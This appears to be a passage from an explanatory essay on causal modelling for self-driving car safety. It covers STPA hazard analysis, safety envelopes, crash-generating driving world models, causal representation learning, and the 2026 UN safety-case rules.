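Fault trees suit accidents in which something breaks, but Uber's one-second braking delay worked exactly as its engineers intended. STAMP, a framework that Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of broken parts. Its method of analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *RL-STPA* (2026) describes in five steps:

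1. Decide which losses to prevent and where the system's boundaries are.
2. Draw the controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive.
3. Find the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out why those actions might happen.
5. Write requirements that would prevent them.

In the Tempe crash, the controllers included the software, the operator and Uber's managers. Delaying braking for a second was an unsafe control action, and it relied on an operator who got no warning when the delay began. An obvious requirement would be to alert the operator immediately. Analysts could have found this problem without any crash data, although it is easier to see in hindsight.

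ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, recommends STPA together with cause trees, a version of fault trees. Gansch and colleagues object that, for AI components, such methods are either too abstract or depend on assumptions that AI can't satisfy. *RL-STPA* tries to adapt the five steps to control policies learned by reinforcement learning, where no engineer wrote the rule that turns out to be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI, on the grounds that many hazards come from the system around a model rather than its inner workings.

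STPA is most useful for finding dangers that nobody has listed. It considers the worst case and does not calculate probabilities, so it can't determine whether braking or swerving is safer in a particular emergency.

### Limits instead of probabilities

A safety envelope is a set of conditions that a car must never leave. A well-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty of care into safe distances that depend on speeds, response times and braking limits (*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, 2026).

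In the braking example, a car travelling at 12 metres per second with a 0.3-second delay before braking needs 13.9 metres to stop. If someone could step out 10 metres ahead, the car would have to travel at no more than 9.9 metres per second to stop in time. With a 1-second delay, the limit would fall to 6.7 metres per second. Calculating these limits requires no training data and no estimate of how likely anyone is to step out.

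*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a related method called a shield, which overrides a driving program before it can reach an unsafe state. The shield assumes that a pedestrian can move up to 1 metre in any direction every half second, and it allows for a delay in sensing. In simulation, the car never broke the safety rule, but longer delays made the shield brake earlier.

The guarantee holds only if the assumed limits are correct. A metre every half second is 2 metres per second, which a running child can easily exceed. A higher limit would cover the child, but the car would then have to slow down for many more people who were never going to enter the road. An envelope is therefore still a causal model, but it uses worst cases instead of probabilities.

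### Simulators that rarely show a crash

A learned simulator, often called a driving world model, takes a camera image and a planned path and generates video of what would happen next. In principle, a car could simulate each of its options and choose the best. But most recordings of driving end safely, partly because the drivers avoided crashes.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests how survivorship bias affects driving simulators. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two existing simulators, Vista and GEM, images from shortly before 100 real crashes. Even half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in only 9 per cent of cases and GEM in 12 per cent. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished or stayed at a constant distance. Most often, the simulated car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by slowing down. This is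 a basic causal error, because simulating an action requires holding it fixed.

The researchers then trained their own simulator on both crash videos and ordinary driving, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. It generated a collision in 86 per cent of the same cases. It also generated collisions in 8 per cent of 50 safe clips from the crash dataset and in no more than 1 per cent of 100 safe clips from another source.

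Those false alarms could be a serious problem in constant use. If one moment in 10,000 comes just before a collision, a 1 per cent false alarm rate would make more than 99 in 100 alarms false. About 40 per cent of the distinct training clips ended in a crash, so there is no reason to expect the simulator to generate crashes as rarely as they happen in reality.

The new simulator did lead to better choices between two paths. The researchers tested this on 200 difficult scenes in which two driving models disagreed and only one had proposed an acceptable path. Choosing based on Vista's videos gave an average driving score of 0.637, while choosing based on the new simulator gave 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959.

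The researchers also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart in six trials. After the dummy began to cross, the new simulator's results favoured braking at all 30 moments tested, compared with only 9 for Vista. Before the dummy moved, the new simulator's results favoured braking needlessly at 3 of 30 moments, compared with none for Vista. A human was driving, and the simulators only compared continuing with braking. The trials therefore support the new simulator's results on when to brake but don't show that it could have stopped the van in time.

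An investigator studying a particular crash also needs a simulator to use the whole recording, including what happened after the moment being changed, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* Pearl calls this step abduction. In the wet-road example, it kept the rain and the pedestrian's distance as they were. Driving simulators usually skip it because they receive only the part of the recording before the change. Suppose a car came out of a side street later in the recording. A simulator used to predict what would have happened if the recording car had accelerated may generate a plausible street without that other car.

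To measure this, Zhang and colleagues built 186 cases in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator that can provide the right answer by replaying the same world with a different action. On a scale from 0 (event left out) to 1 (event reproduced), Vista scored 0.38 and another learned simulator, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31. When the researchers copied what the real recording showed into the new camera view and let the simulators fill in the rest, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. The method took 90 to 108 seconds per case, which is far too slow for driving but fine for an investigation.

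In these cases, the other road users followed a script and did not react to the car. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable for the first second or so after a change, since people take about that long to respond. Their method could therefore help show what a camera would have recorded at a lower speed, but not how a pedestrian would have responded to a horn several seconds earlier.

### Learning the variables from images

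People choose the variables in a fault tree or a braking equation, but a camera supplies only pixels. Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables, such as each pedestrian's position, in a form that can be used to answer questions about interventions.

Causal representation learning does not yet work reliably, even in simple settings. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested several methods on an optical experiment whose true causes they controlled. None consistently recovered those causes, and most also failed on a simpler, synthetic version of the data.

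*CausalVerse* (2025) found a similar gap in simulated scenes, such as a ball on a slope, when the data did not meet the methods' assumptions. One method, contrastive learning, averaged 0.97 on a measure of whether its representation contained information about groups of variables. It averaged 0.43 on a measure of whether it had separated the individual variables, which it was not designed to do. A representation like this might mix a pedestrian's speed with the road's grip, so that nobody could change one without changing the other.

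Progress is also hard to measure. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that each of the usual measures of success fails in at least one common type of test. Even recovering the right variables may not be enough. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example where a method recovers them as well as the theory guarantees, but the resulting model's predictions about interventions are not valid without further assumptions. For now, a car's designers can reason more reliably with variables they can name and measure, such as distance and speed.

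### Testing the model and making the case

The most direct test of a causal model is to have it predict the effects of interventions that were not in its training data. *BranchDrive* (2026) provides data suited to this test. It starts several simulated drives from the same history, gives each a different driving policy, and records the results. Developers could train a model on some of the policies and test it on the others. The paper presents the dataset as a test of choices among a fixed set of actions, not as proof of what would happen on a real road.

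Another test is to edit a scene and check that only the right things change, as Oh and Lee did when they hid the cause of an accident. The Wisconsin researchers gave another road user a new path in 158 scenes. In their simulator's videos, vehicles moved sideways 96 per cent as far as specified, and pedestrians 84 per cent. This is good evidence that the simulator follows instructions, but weaker evidence that it shows the consequences of a change correctly.

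Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, so they can check the braking part of a model thoroughly. But a dummy on a cart doesn't react to the car, and researchers can't ethically stage a near miss to find out how a real person would respond.

Because every test leaves something out, regulators increasingly ask for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. It is central to the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must:

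- run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system;
- show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible;
- demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads;
- monitor and report how the vehicles perform after release;
- record safety-relevant data;
- match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. Shortly before the vote, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) listed a further requirement that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools.

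National and regional rules overlap with these. An EU regulation on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a session in which China's representative said that China based its rules on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

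The UN list doesn't require an explicit causal model, but a manufacturer can hardly avoid making causal claims. To argue that a car matches a competent human driver, the manufacturer has to estimate what such a driver would have done in the same situations. Simulated tests support the argument only if the car's actions have the same effects in the simulator as they would on a real road. A simulator like Vista, which showed nine in ten real crashes ending safely, could make a dangerous car look safe. The proposal to document each simulator's limitations is important because a general claim of credibility could hide this kind of fault.

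### Would slower cars do more good?

One could reasonably object that simpler measures would save more lives than better causal models. In the braking example, driving 2 metres per second slower cuts the chance of serious injury or death from 13 to 2 per cent, and it requires no simulator or prediction of what the pedestrian will do.

Research on road safety supports this. Monfort and Mueller find that the chance of serious injury or death reaches 10 per cent at an impact speed of 24 km/h (15 mph), and they suggest a 15 mph speed limit where there are many pedestrians. They cite a study of 40 European cities in which crashes, injuries and deaths fell after the cities introduced a 30 km/h limit. They also cite an assessment in which cars with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians had a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes. These comparisons could be partly confounded, for example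 if safer drivers buy cars with better brakes, but physics also gives reason to expect that lower speeds and automatic braking reduce harm.

Restricting where a car operates also helps, because the model has less to cover. A car that never drives in snow doesn't need a model of braking on snow. But unusual events still happen inside the permitted area. In San Francisco, a rule that normally makes a car safer led it to drag a woman along the road. More generally, according to Di and colleagues, control by predefined rules is predictable but works poorly in new situations, whereas control that aims at good outcomes adapts better but is harder to interpret.

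A wrong causal model can also do harm. Suppose an engineer leaves the weather out of Gansch and colleagues' graph of the camera. The model would then estimate that the camera would miss 4.76 per cent of objects if they were all brightly lit, when the right figure is 5.85. More data would narrow the margin of error without moving the estimate closer to 5.85. The engineer would have a precise estimate, apparently backed by causal analysis, that supports a change that makes the camera worse.

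The objection seems right about priorities, but safety margins have drawbacks too. If someone could step out from behind a parked car only 3 metres ahead, the car in the braking example could travel at no more than 4.7 metres per second, or 17 km/h. Few people would accept that speed on every street with parked cars, so somebody has to decide where the risk justifies it. Choosing a speed limit also requires a causal model, though a simple one that engineers have tested thoroughly. It makes sense to use such models to set speeds and margins first. More detailed causal models are worth developing for decisions that a margin can't settle, such as whether to move again after hitting something.
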